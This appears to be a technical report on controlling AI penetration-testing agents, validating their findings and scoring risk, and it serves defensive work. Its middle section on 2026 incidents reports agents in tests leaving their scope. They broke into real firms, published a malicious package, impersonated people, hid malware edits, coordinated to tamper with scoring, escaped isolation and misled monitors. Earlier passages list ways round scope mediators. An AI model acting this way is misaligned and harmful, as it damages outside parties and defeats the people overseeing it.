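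*From Capability to Assurance* also warns about addresses written in unusual number formats and web addresses with extra text before the host name. The mediator should convert every address to one standard form before it checks the scope, which Noumi and colleagues' algorithm does not do.

In Leong's experiment with files, the models were allowed to delete files only inside one folder, but the folder contained a link to a place outside it. In 34 attempts, a model tried to delete something through the link. A check of the written path would have allowed all 34, while a check that followed the link refused them all. It also refused the other 49 attempts to delete something outside the folder. Leong notes that these checks give the same answer every time by design, so the result shows that the code works but not how it would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

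With shared hosting, one IP address may serve the websites of hundreds of unrelated companies, so a firewall rule that permits the address permits all of them. The mediator has to check the site name inside the request as well as the address. It also depends on the source it uses to look up who each address belongs to. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor applies its rule correctly.

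Requests can also bypass the mediator. Lin and colleagues' agent could take administrator rights on its machine without a password, so it could have switched off a mediator running there. Tools can do more than their names suggest. Leong's prototype checked calls to its deletion tool, but its file-listing tool passed its path straight to the operating system. A general-purpose command line is even harder to control, since one approved script can open many connections. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system, so it can block a hidden connection while the rest of the script continues.

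None of these controls covers connections that start from the target. If the agent breaks into the refunds server and runs a command there, that server can contact the partner bank. The mediator processes only a command to a permitted host, and the connection to the bank doesn't pass through the firewall around the agent's machine. The payments company can require approval for any command on a captured machine, as it already does for using a discovered password on another machine. It can also restrict what the refunds servers themselves may contact.

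An address check limits where the agent's requests go, but it cannot limit their effects. If the agent may publish to a public registry, where programmers share code, a package it uploads can run on strangers' computers, as happened in 2026. *Kairos* separates changes to the operator's own data, which software can prepare in a copy and discard, from actions that affect outside parties, which cannot be undone once sent. The company can keep the registry off the list of permitted addresses, or permit downloads and block uploads. The agent can also damage permitted targets. In Leong's experiment, planted instructions led the models to delete files inside the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials, and the checks allowed the deletions, as the rules required.

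### What still depends on the model

Some of the payments company's limits are easy to turn into a check, and others leave part of the work to the model:

| Limit | What enforces it | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test only listed hosts | Mediator and firewall | Not using a captured host to reach others |
| Stop at 5 a.m. | Token expiry and deadlines | Leaving nothing half finished |
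| Use the outside login service only to sign in | Mediator permits named test accounts on the sign-in page | Not sending a sign-in request that works as an attack |
| Change no records | Mediator blocks request types and pages known to change data | Recognising a page that changes data unexpectedly |
| Interrupt no service | Rate limits and time caps | Recognising that a server is struggling |

Aikido's agents can reach a customer's login portal, so Aikido relies on the model to follow its instructions not to attack the portal. Shah calls this a soft boundary.

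A helpdesk task in *ScopeBench* shows how a rule can miss a violation. The agent had an ordinary user's login and instructions not to change who owned a support ticket. The site's documentation listed an internal page that reassigned tickets through a GET request. A mediator that permitted GET requests to this host would have let the agent reassign a ticket and read its confidential contents. An engineer could block the page, but only after learning that it existed. In some runs the model found the page in the documentation and stopped without using it.

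Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, argue that the same action can be within or outside the scope depending on its target and context, which no fixed policy can list in advance. A list of hosts solves much of the target problem, but context is harder to handle. *Kairos* reaches a similar conclusion about intent: a monitor that can only allow or block actions will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through. Holding doubtful actions for a reviewer reduces both errors but takes 20 minutes per case.

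*AgentBouncer* applies fixed rules first, then has a second model judge whether any request the rules do not cover is necessary and safe. The model can also extend its approval of one file to everything in a folder above it. That may suit the programming agents *AgentBouncer* was built for, but in a security test it would let a model widen the scope during the session. The payments company could let a second model refuse actions or send them to a reviewer, but not approve any.

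The choice of model therefore matters even with a strict mediator. In *ScopeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on staying within scope. Other models with similar capability differed widely in how well they stayed within scope. An operator should measure capability and staying within scope separately, and do so again when the provider changes the model.

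Stating the scope in the prompt also helps, even though the mediator enforces it. A model given the limits makes fewer out-of-scope proposals, and someone has to find out why it made each one that was refused. If 1% of 1,000 proposals a night were out of scope, the payments company's reviewers would have ten refusals to investigate each morning, which would take more than three hours at their usual pace.

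## When test agents attacked outside systems in 2026

In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute found that agents in their tests had attacked organisations that had no part in those tests. Most of the agents were attempting *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The testers wanted to measure what the models could do, so they usually switched off the *classifiers*, filters that block help with cyberattacks. In each case, at least one of the limits that the payments company relies on was missing or failed.

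### Anthropic's capture-the-flag runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which the company's Claude models reached three real organisations. Anthropic had given each model a fictional company to attack and a flag to find. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access and did not list the systems in scope. The models could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

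In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with almost the same name as a real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the fictional target without finding the flag. It then came across the real company's website, broke in, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 read a document in its practice network with instructions for new employees to install a software package from PyPI, a public registry of Python packages. No package of that name existed, so the model published a malicious one. This took about 1,300 more actions, including searches for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

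After 24 hours, the test environment shut down an unreleased research model's practice target. The model then searched for the target on the internet, scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic started looking only on 23 July, after the disclosure of an attack by OpenAI's agents, and searched the records of 141,006 runs. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported in September. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it went on to break into an outside machine. This incident brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

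The exercises lacked a tested network block. In Opus 4.7's exercise, a single attempt to reach an outside website from the agent's machine would have exposed the mistake. In other exercises, agents could reach outside systems through the practice targets, so a tester would have had to check the connection from those machines too.

### How the models reacted to signs of a real target

Each of the three models that Anthropic reported on in July encountered evidence that it was attacking a real organisation. Anthropic later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence to see what would have changed the models' actions.

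| Model | What it wrote about the target | What it did | What changed its actions in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Continued | A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate of action against the target from 69% to 23%; a direct note from the operator cut it to zero |
| Mythos 5 | Possibly real at first, then a simulation | Continued | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet |
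| Research model | A replica of the internet, and much later a real company | Stopped | A statement inserted into its own reasoning that the target was real |

When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had decided to stop, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. This weakens Anthropic's July interpretation of that decision as a possible sign that newer models behave better.

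Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system when it saw each piece of evidence in isolation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the run one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had treated only 1% that way. In reruns of the point where the model committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the target was real made it more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It still went ahead with publishing about as often as before.

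Anthropic also tried inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old. The payments company's harness could therefore repeat the scope with every result it returns. This takes little effort, but the mediator is still necessary because Mythos 5 continued in some reruns even with a fresh reminder.

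Allowing the research model to give up helped more. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

### AISI's practice networks

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in an AISI test took sustained action against real people, as mentioned in an earlier section. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected practice networks and retrieve a flag, and the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what else they could or could not do online.

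AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. According to Willison (2026), who quotes from AISI's technical report, the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the challenge. It invented people to vouch for the change and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the change.

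One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found and followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Sol also put a server carrying attack code on the open internet, although OpenAI found no evidence that anyone outside had used it.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases the agents failed only because people were alert. The runs lacked a control on which outside systems the agents could contact and for what purpose, although AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

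### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack that OpenAI disclosed in July happened during a cybersecurity test of its own agents. The agents got past the isolation OpenAI had set up and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that more than 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how to tamper with the test's automatic scoring. No alarm alerted OpenAI in time, and the company took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

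METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The review focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or earlier incidents in training. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth an estimated $400,000.

An OpenAI model also broke into a real website during Irregular's exercises and used credentials it found. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and the fictional target's name matched the website's domain. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. As in Anthropic's runs, the missing limit was a working network block.

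In a later OpenAI case, an agent got online from an environment that was supposed to be completely isolated. Monitoring flagged it within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent ran for more than two hours, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*.

Outsiders cannot always tell whose agent carried out an attack. The research company Transluce reported that AI agents had tried and failed to break into a Canadian and a US government website. According to 444.hu's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), the methods resembled ones Transluce had earlier attributed to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce was not confident enough to attribute these attempts to OpenAI.

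### Gemini agents and Epoch AI's website

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon behave when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and told them never to stop or give up. The agents had internet access, and the model's built-in safeguards were on.

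On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the nonprofit behind the benchmark. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up. They also sent Epoch 487 messages, posing as its employees in some of them. Epoch noticed the traffic on its own. Trajectory Labs found out by reading the agents' transcripts and contacted Epoch the next morning.

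The two organisations then moved the test to a copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real site, despite several attempts to block them. Epoch later agreed to further tests with internet access, and agents attacked its real systems again. Trajectory Labs suspended all such testing on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*

The first missing limit was the owner's permission. Trajectory Labs admitted that it had started without Epoch's consent and had relied too much on the model's own safeguards, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*. Epoch has not independently confirmed which model was involved.

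### Separating the causes

Open networks made most of these attacks possible. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Irregular left its connection open by accident, while AISI did so deliberately, having judged it acceptable for weaker models, and did not reconsider soon enough. Help Net Security reports that AISI's Zero Energy network still had its router error after a security company had helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. The payments company should therefore test its finished network as well as review the plan.

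Telling the models, falsely, that there was no internet probably did more harm than saying nothing about it. They could then explain every real system they encountered as part of the exercise, and Mythos 5 even treated the security scanners that installed its package as actors in it. Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but assumed that any system it could reach was authorised, and nothing in its prompt contradicted that. In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But in AISI's runs, the prompt named the networks in scope and Mythos 5 still went outside them, which is evidence against relying on such a statement.

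Several agents went outside their scope after their task had become impossible, or seemed to. One target had shut down and another was unreachable. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. Impossible tasks can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs with correct instructions. But part of an ordinary security test can also become impossible to complete, for example when a server on the payments company's list is switched off for repair, so the agent needs to be able to record "could not test" and move on.

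The agents kept going after reaching these dead ends, which led them to attack outside systems. In one set of reruns, Anthropic gave the research model unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real targets, but in every rerun it began searching for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, whereas the payments company's credential expires after six hours. A time limit would have shortened some of the attacks, but Mythos 5 reached the internet within its first 30 actions.

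Late monitoring let the attacks continue. AISI took up to three days to notice, and Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Giving a monitor access to the agent's reasoning does not always help. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's talk of a simulation misled it. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

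### Faulty set-up or faulty judgement

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. Anthropic had told the models that there was no internet, so they arguably had reason to treat what they found as simulated. In September, it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task. It still regards the configuration error as the immediate cause.

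Several outside commentators put more weight on how the tests were set up. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, argues that the models in AISI's test broke no rules and only found loopholes in them. His argument fits the fact that the prompt didn't mention internet use. It fits less well with the list of networks in scope, or with an agent that altered its earlier posts after someone accused it of spreading malware. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power.

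AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and it can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI nevertheless called the Mythos 5 run its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

The best evidence that the choice of model matters comes from a test in which Anthropic gave several models the same simulated contest, whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic also admits that it left some training exercises in respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected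 that they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake.

The best evidence that the test set-up matters comes from Irregular's exercises, where models from two rival companies attacked real websites under the same false instruction. Better isolation would have prevented both attacks, but it might not have been enough in the Hugging Face case, where the agents overcame the isolation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Operators therefore have reason both to test their network controls and to choose a model that stays within scope.

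Most of the evidence about Claude's judgement comes from Anthropic's own experiments. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Its November report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic is separate from that investigation (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is narrower still. It drew only on Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication.

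### What carries over to commercial agents

The most obvious difference from ordinary use is the missing classifiers. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its newer models would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July, and that the instructions alone triggered them because they described an attack. This is less reassuring for the payments company than for most users, because a classifier that blocks a capture-the-flag exercise would probably also block a nightly security test, so the company might need a model with weaker filters. The Gemini agents attacked Epoch AI even though their safeguards were on.

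A filter that judges each action separately may interfere less with legitimate work, but it can also miss more. Anthropic tried one from its programming tool and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like a normal contest.

The contest format also matters because a contestant expects the network to be artificial and every machine on it to be a fair target. An agent at the payments company knows from the start that the hosts are real, so it has less reason to assume a target is simulated. It could still repeat Opus 4.7's mistake of treating a reachable system as an authorised one. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a testing agent receives that kind of instruction.

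None of these figures is a failure rate for commercial agents. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 came from a search that missed at least one incident, and the total includes many different exercises. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 came from a single evaluation with open internet access and some faulty prompts. The 82% for Mythos 5 came from a simulation in which an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that concluded their surroundings were fake were correct. To estimate its own rate, the payments company would have to run its agent, with its own prompts and limits, on an isolated copy of its network.

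## Checking findings and updating risk scores

An agent that stays within its scope can still be wrong about what it finds there. ARTEMIS, the agent in the university study, mistook a "200 OK" response for a successful login. The error occurred when a language model interpreted the server's reply. The operator needs a way to check such interpretations that does not rely on a model's judgement. Findings are worth turning into risk scores only after this check.

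### Receipts and validators

A receipt can be a web server's reply, a transcript of a command, an error message, or a call that the target makes back to a server the tester controls. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, each receipt records the target, the action that produced it, the time and a digital fingerprint of the content. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then decides whether the receipts support the claim:

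1. Match each receipt to an earlier logged action against a target in scope. The program drops any receipt that it cannot match.
2. Find the *validator*, the fixed test for that type of weakness. If there isn't one, the finding goes to a person.
3. Check that every kind of receipt the validator requires is there.
4. Look for a receipt that contradicts the claim. If there is one, reject the finding.
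5. Confirm the finding if the receipts pass the validator's test. Otherwise, mark it for review.

The first step catches a transcript the model made up, because no logged action matches it, but it does not detect false contents in a real reply from a hostile target.

To confirm that one customer can read another's record, the validator needs one receipt showing the record as its owner sees it and another showing the same content opened from a different account. It rejects the claim if the two accounts are the same or the replies are just a login page. To confirm that visitors can send commands to a database through a web form, the reply to the attack must differ from the reply to an ordinary request, and the difference must recur when the test is repeated.

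The payments company could write a validator that prevents ARTEMIS's mistake. The validator would require the agent to submit a page that only a logged-in user can see, along with the server's reply to a deliberately wrong password. It would reject the finding if the "successful" login and the wrong password produced the same page. Because the specification allows one password attempt per account per hour, the agent would have to wait an hour before trying the wrong password.

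Many findings combine a proven fact with an unproven consequence. An agent might report that a login page accepts unlimited attempts and that attackers can therefore take over every account, when its receipts support only the first claim. The harness in *From Capability to Assurance* keeps the supported part as a finding and removes the rest, so the operator still learns about a real weakness when the agent has exaggerated its consequences. If the supported part is true but harmless, the harness records it as an observation.

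### Why a second model's agreement is not evidence

Asking a second model whether a finding looks right takes less work but is a weaker check, because the model reads the same reply without making a new observation of the target. It may misread "200 OK" just as the first model did. *From Capability to Assurance* states that "model agreement is not evidence", and its harness lets several models vote only on findings that have already passed the validators.

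A second opinion can still remove false findings, and Noumi and colleagues calculate how many. They were testing whether AI models would give harmful answers. Their first check looked for telltale phrases and counted many refusals as successful attacks because the refusals quoted those phrases. Their calculation also applies to any error-prone check for something rare.

Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 50 really succeed. The first check catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly passes 30% of the failures:

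- real successes passed: 0.9 × 50 = 45
- failures passed: 0.3 × 950 = 285
- share of passed attempts that are real: 45 / 330 = 14%

The check is right far more often than it is wrong, but there are 19 times as many failures as successes, so most of what it passes is false. Now add a second check that also catches 90% of real successes, wrongly passes only 10% of failures, and makes its errors independently of the first:

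- real successes passed: 0.9 × 45 = 40.5
- failures passed: 0.1 × 285 = 28.5
- share that are real: 40.5 / 69 = 59%

The payments company's three reviewers would need more than four and a half days to review 330 findings, but could review 69 in a day. However, the two checks together lose about 10 of the 50 real successes.

The gain comes from multiplication. Divide the rate at which a check catches real successes by the rate at which it wrongly passes failures, and call the result L. The first check has L = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 and the second has L = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds that a finding is real after both checks are

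(50 / 950) × 3 × 9 = 1.42,

which is the same as 59%. The multiplication is valid only if the two checks err independently. Noumi and colleagues warn that two checks from the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. The table shows what happens if the second check simply repeats the first one's verdict in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest.

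| Cases where the second check repeats the first | Real successes passed | Failures passed | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 28.5 | 59% |
| 20% | 41.4 | 79.8 | 34% |
| 50% | 42.8 | 156.8 | 21% |
| All | 45 | 285 | 14% |

A second check loses more than half of its benefit if it simply repeats the first verdict in one case in five. Noumi and colleagues therefore want the second check to use a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. A validator that collects a fresh receipt meets the last two of these criteria.

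All of these figures are modelled rather than measured. Noumi and colleagues chose their rates for illustration. In their own example, the second check catches 85%, which gives 57%. They report no measured accuracy for their product, which did not yet have an independent second model. The payments company could measure its own rates by planting known weaknesses in an isolated copy of its network and counting what each check passes.

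### When a result could not be judged

Some tests end without an answer because the connection breaks, the mediator refuses a step, the model provider's filter blocks the output, or time runs out. The harness should record these as *could not be judged*, a third outcome alongside confirmed and rejected. It should also use this label for findings whose receipts are incomplete or whose type has no validator. Noumi and colleagues also apply it when a judging model changes its verdict after the instructions are reworded.

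Noumi and colleagues found that many test tools record such cases as failed attacks. This probably matters more than it would if the missing results were a random sample, because a provider's filter is most likely to block the output of an attack that is working. Suppose that 40% of the real successes in the earlier example cannot be judged, compared with 10% of the failures. If the harness counts all of them as failed attacks, the first check passes only 27 of the 50 real successes instead of 45, which makes the network look safer than it is.

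A gap can also arise without an error message. Noumi and colleagues saw sub-agents finish normally without writing a required file, and the next stage then skipped a whole type of weakness. They added a few lines of ordinary code that check for the file and, if it is missing, write an empty record with a warning.

Even when an agent runs an attack to the end and fails, that may be weak evidence that the target is safe. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built 12 practice systems, each with a known way in. The autonomous agents PentestAgent and VulnBot succeeded in 3% and 6% of runs, respectively. A failed attack by either was therefore almost no evidence that a system was safe, though both agents used much older models than those that solved Zero Energy.

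Strict validators can also miss real weaknesses. *From Capability to Assurance* reports tests of a practice website known to have a database weakness. The harness scheduled 245 agents but confirmed nothing, because the runs stopped before any agent had collected the two contrasting replies that the validator requires. The paper's author, who also developed the harness, says this result was correct under the harness's evidence rule but was still a false negative. A nightly report therefore needs to state how many tests reached a verdict.

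### What the public scores measure

Once a weakness is confirmed, the company has to decide how soon to repair it. Three public systems can help. Much of their data concerns flaws with a CVE record, a numbered entry in a public list of known vulnerabilities.

| System | Result | Current version | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity from 0 to 10 | 4.0 | In its basic form, the likelihood of attack and the importance of the server |
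| EPSS | Probability that exploitation activity occurs in the next 30 days | 5, from June 2026 | The harm an attack would do |
| SSVC | A decision about how urgently to respond | September 2025 release | Any ranking among cases with the same decision |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) starts with a base score built from fixed properties of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, needs a login, or could read and change data. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS, states that the base score measures severity and warns against using it alone. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes it as a worst-case score that is not specific to any system.

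Severity is only part of risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and what the attacker would reach. A flaw gets the same base score on an internet-facing refunds server as on an isolated practice machine with invented records. CVSS version 4.0 also has metrics for current threats and the operator's own environment, but the operator must supply them. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides only the base metrics.

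The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited, which CVSS leaves out. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes how a group of more than 170 experts designed version 3 to learn entirely from data. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, an earlier version used about 1,400 signals from sources such as exploit databases and threat reports. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announces the current version, which scores more than 318,000 CVEs. On a test where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1, it scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4. Empirical Security ran that test itself and sells services based on EPSS. It also makes a good case against ranking by severity alone, because a company that fixed everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher would have to fix more than half of all published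 vulnerabilities.

An EPSS score of 4% concerns exploitation activity anywhere, not the chance that someone will attack the payments company. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells users to get the rest of a risk analysis from other methods. EPSS also gives no score to a weakness without a CVE, such as a default password on one company's server. This is a large gap for a testing agent, since 83 of the 291 weaknesses in the practice systems that Yang and colleagues built had no CVE.

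The SSVC method replaces the numeric score with a decision tree. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes the tree it uses in *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The tree combines five factors to reach one of four decisions. The factors are whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether an attack can be automated, how much essential work depends on the product, and the effect on public well-being. "Track" and "Track*" mean repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means repairing it sooner, and "Act" means repairing it as soon as possible, with senior leaders involved.

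CISA built its tree for government and critical infrastructure. A tree for organisations that install and run software would suit the payments company better, and *SSVC September 2025 Release (v2025.9)* (2025) includes a decision table for such organisations. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* requires every question and outcome to be explainable to a non-expert, so a manager can see which answer made a case urgent and dispute it. This is harder with a probability from a model with hundreds of inputs.

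### Demonstrated and potential severity

Suppose the agent finds a published flaw in the refunds server's web software that lets visitors open pages without logging in. It proves this by opening a settings page that contains no customer data. The flaw might also let an attacker read and alter refund records, but the agent needs approval to open those records and may never change them. If the severity score reflected only what the agent had done, the flaw would look minor and would be repaired later than if the agent had broken the rules and altered a refund.

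*From Capability to Assurance* avoids this by recording two numbers. Let g be the CVSS base score:

demonstrated severity = min(g, cap)

potential severity = g

The cap depends on how far the agent got:

| What the agent showed | Highest demonstrated severity |
|---|---|
| It reached the weak point but obtained no data | 6.9 |
| It read data | 8.9 |
| It changed data | 9.4 |
| It ran its own code, or crossed into another system | 10.0 |

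The formula starts both numbers from the same g, so they differ little once the agent has read anything. The paper's worked example more usefully scores the proven effects separately from the possible ones. Under CVSS 3.1, the version the paper uses, limited reading of data through the refunds flaw scores 5.3, while full access to read and alter the records scores 9.1. The company would record 5.3 as the demonstrated severity and 9.1 as the potential severity, and would use the higher number to set the repair date.

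The potential score needs its own safeguard, because a model can describe a severe outcome for any flaw. Noumi and colleagues assign severity from a fixed table instead of asking a model. The payments company could take potential severity from the flaw's published record or, if there is none, from a table of severities that its engineers have agreed on for each type of weakness.

### One score over a week

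The company could combine these ingredients in a simple risk score:

score = 100 × p × a × h

Here p is the probability that the flaw is present, a is the estimated probability of exploitation, and h is the harm, calculated as potential severity divided by 10. For the refunds flaw, h stays at 0.91 all week. The other values are invented.

| Day | Event | p | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The validator confirms the new finding | 0.90 | 0.04 | 3.3 |
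| Tuesday | An engineer installs a fix, and the retest is clean | 0.47 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Thursday | The next retest runs out of time | 0.47 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Friday | CISA reports that attackers are exploiting the flaw elsewhere | 0.47 | 1 | 43 |

On Monday, p is 0.90 because even a confirmed finding can be wrong, and a is the flaw's EPSS score.

The score falls on Tuesday, but not to zero. Let s be the probability that the retest finds the flaw if it is still there, and assume that the retest never finds a flaw that isn't there. After a clean result,

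new p = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

With s = 0.9, this gives 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47. To be cautious, the company does not also lower p for the engineer's report that the fix is in place. If the retest were as weak as VulnBot, with s = 0.06, a clean result would lower p only from 0.90 to 0.89. A second clean result from the same retest would lower p less than the formula implies, because anything that hid the flaw on Tuesday could hide it again.

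Thursday's test was inconclusive, so the harness left p unchanged and added the label "limited by time". If it had counted the unfinished test as clean, p would have dropped to 0.08, and Friday's score would have been 7.5 instead of 43.

On Friday, the company's server is unchanged, but CISA has added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws with evidence of active exploitation. The company no longer needs to forecast whether attackers will use the flaw, so it sets a to 1. TripleHelix (2026), in *Alert CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*, reposts a CISA notice about a new directive that requires US federal agencies to prioritise rapid repairs and reinforces the catalogue's importance. The payments company is not a federal agency, but it could also treat a catalogue listing as a reason to act quickly and finish Thursday's test at once.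 If the company had used demonstrated severity in the formula, Friday's score would have been 25.

### How scores mislead

A risk score can become outdated even if its value hasn't changed. For example, a clean retest from March is weak evidence about a server that has had two software updates since. The harness should therefore store a date with every input and order a new test when the evidence passes a set age or the server changes.

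Public data can also be out of date or incomplete. VulnCheck's *Expanding Vulnerability Enrichment* lists the CVEs that NIST, the US standards institute that runs the NVD, has prioritised since 15 April 2026: those in CISA's catalogue, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software it has defined as critical. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE has supplied one. NIST has moved older CVEs still awaiting analysis into a category named "Not Scheduled", except those in CISA's catalogue. A harness that reads a missing score as zero will put unscored flaws at the bottom of the list. Scores can also be too high, because NVD scores are based on the worst case when a vendor withholds details, and a flaw about which nothing is known gets 10.0.

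CVSS scores are less certain than their decimals suggest. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares the values that GitHub and NIST gave to the same flaws. For CVE-2026-39848, they agreed on only five of the eight values. GitHub thought an attack needed no action by a user and exposed some confidential data, but NIST disagreed on both.

EPSS scores can change because the model has changed. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows a rise from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, and its *CVE-2026-5613* shows a rise from 0.09% to 0.69% on the same day. EPSS version 5 came out that day, so the new model probably caused both increases. In the payments company's formula, the first increase would multiply the risk score by almost 18 without any new information about attackers. Storing the EPSS version with each score would let a reviewer see when the model had changed.

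The agent's results also vary between runs. Two of Noumi and colleagues' customers repeated a scan of unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. If an agent makes 500 decisions in a run and each has a 99% chance of coming out the same way next time, two runs have less than a 1% chance of matching throughout. A drop from 12 findings to 10 may therefore be due to this variation alone. A more informative measure is the number of findings that two runs share divided by the number of distinct findings across both. The payments company might also show its managers three or four broad risk bands instead of exact scores, since nobody can defend the difference between a 43 and a 41.

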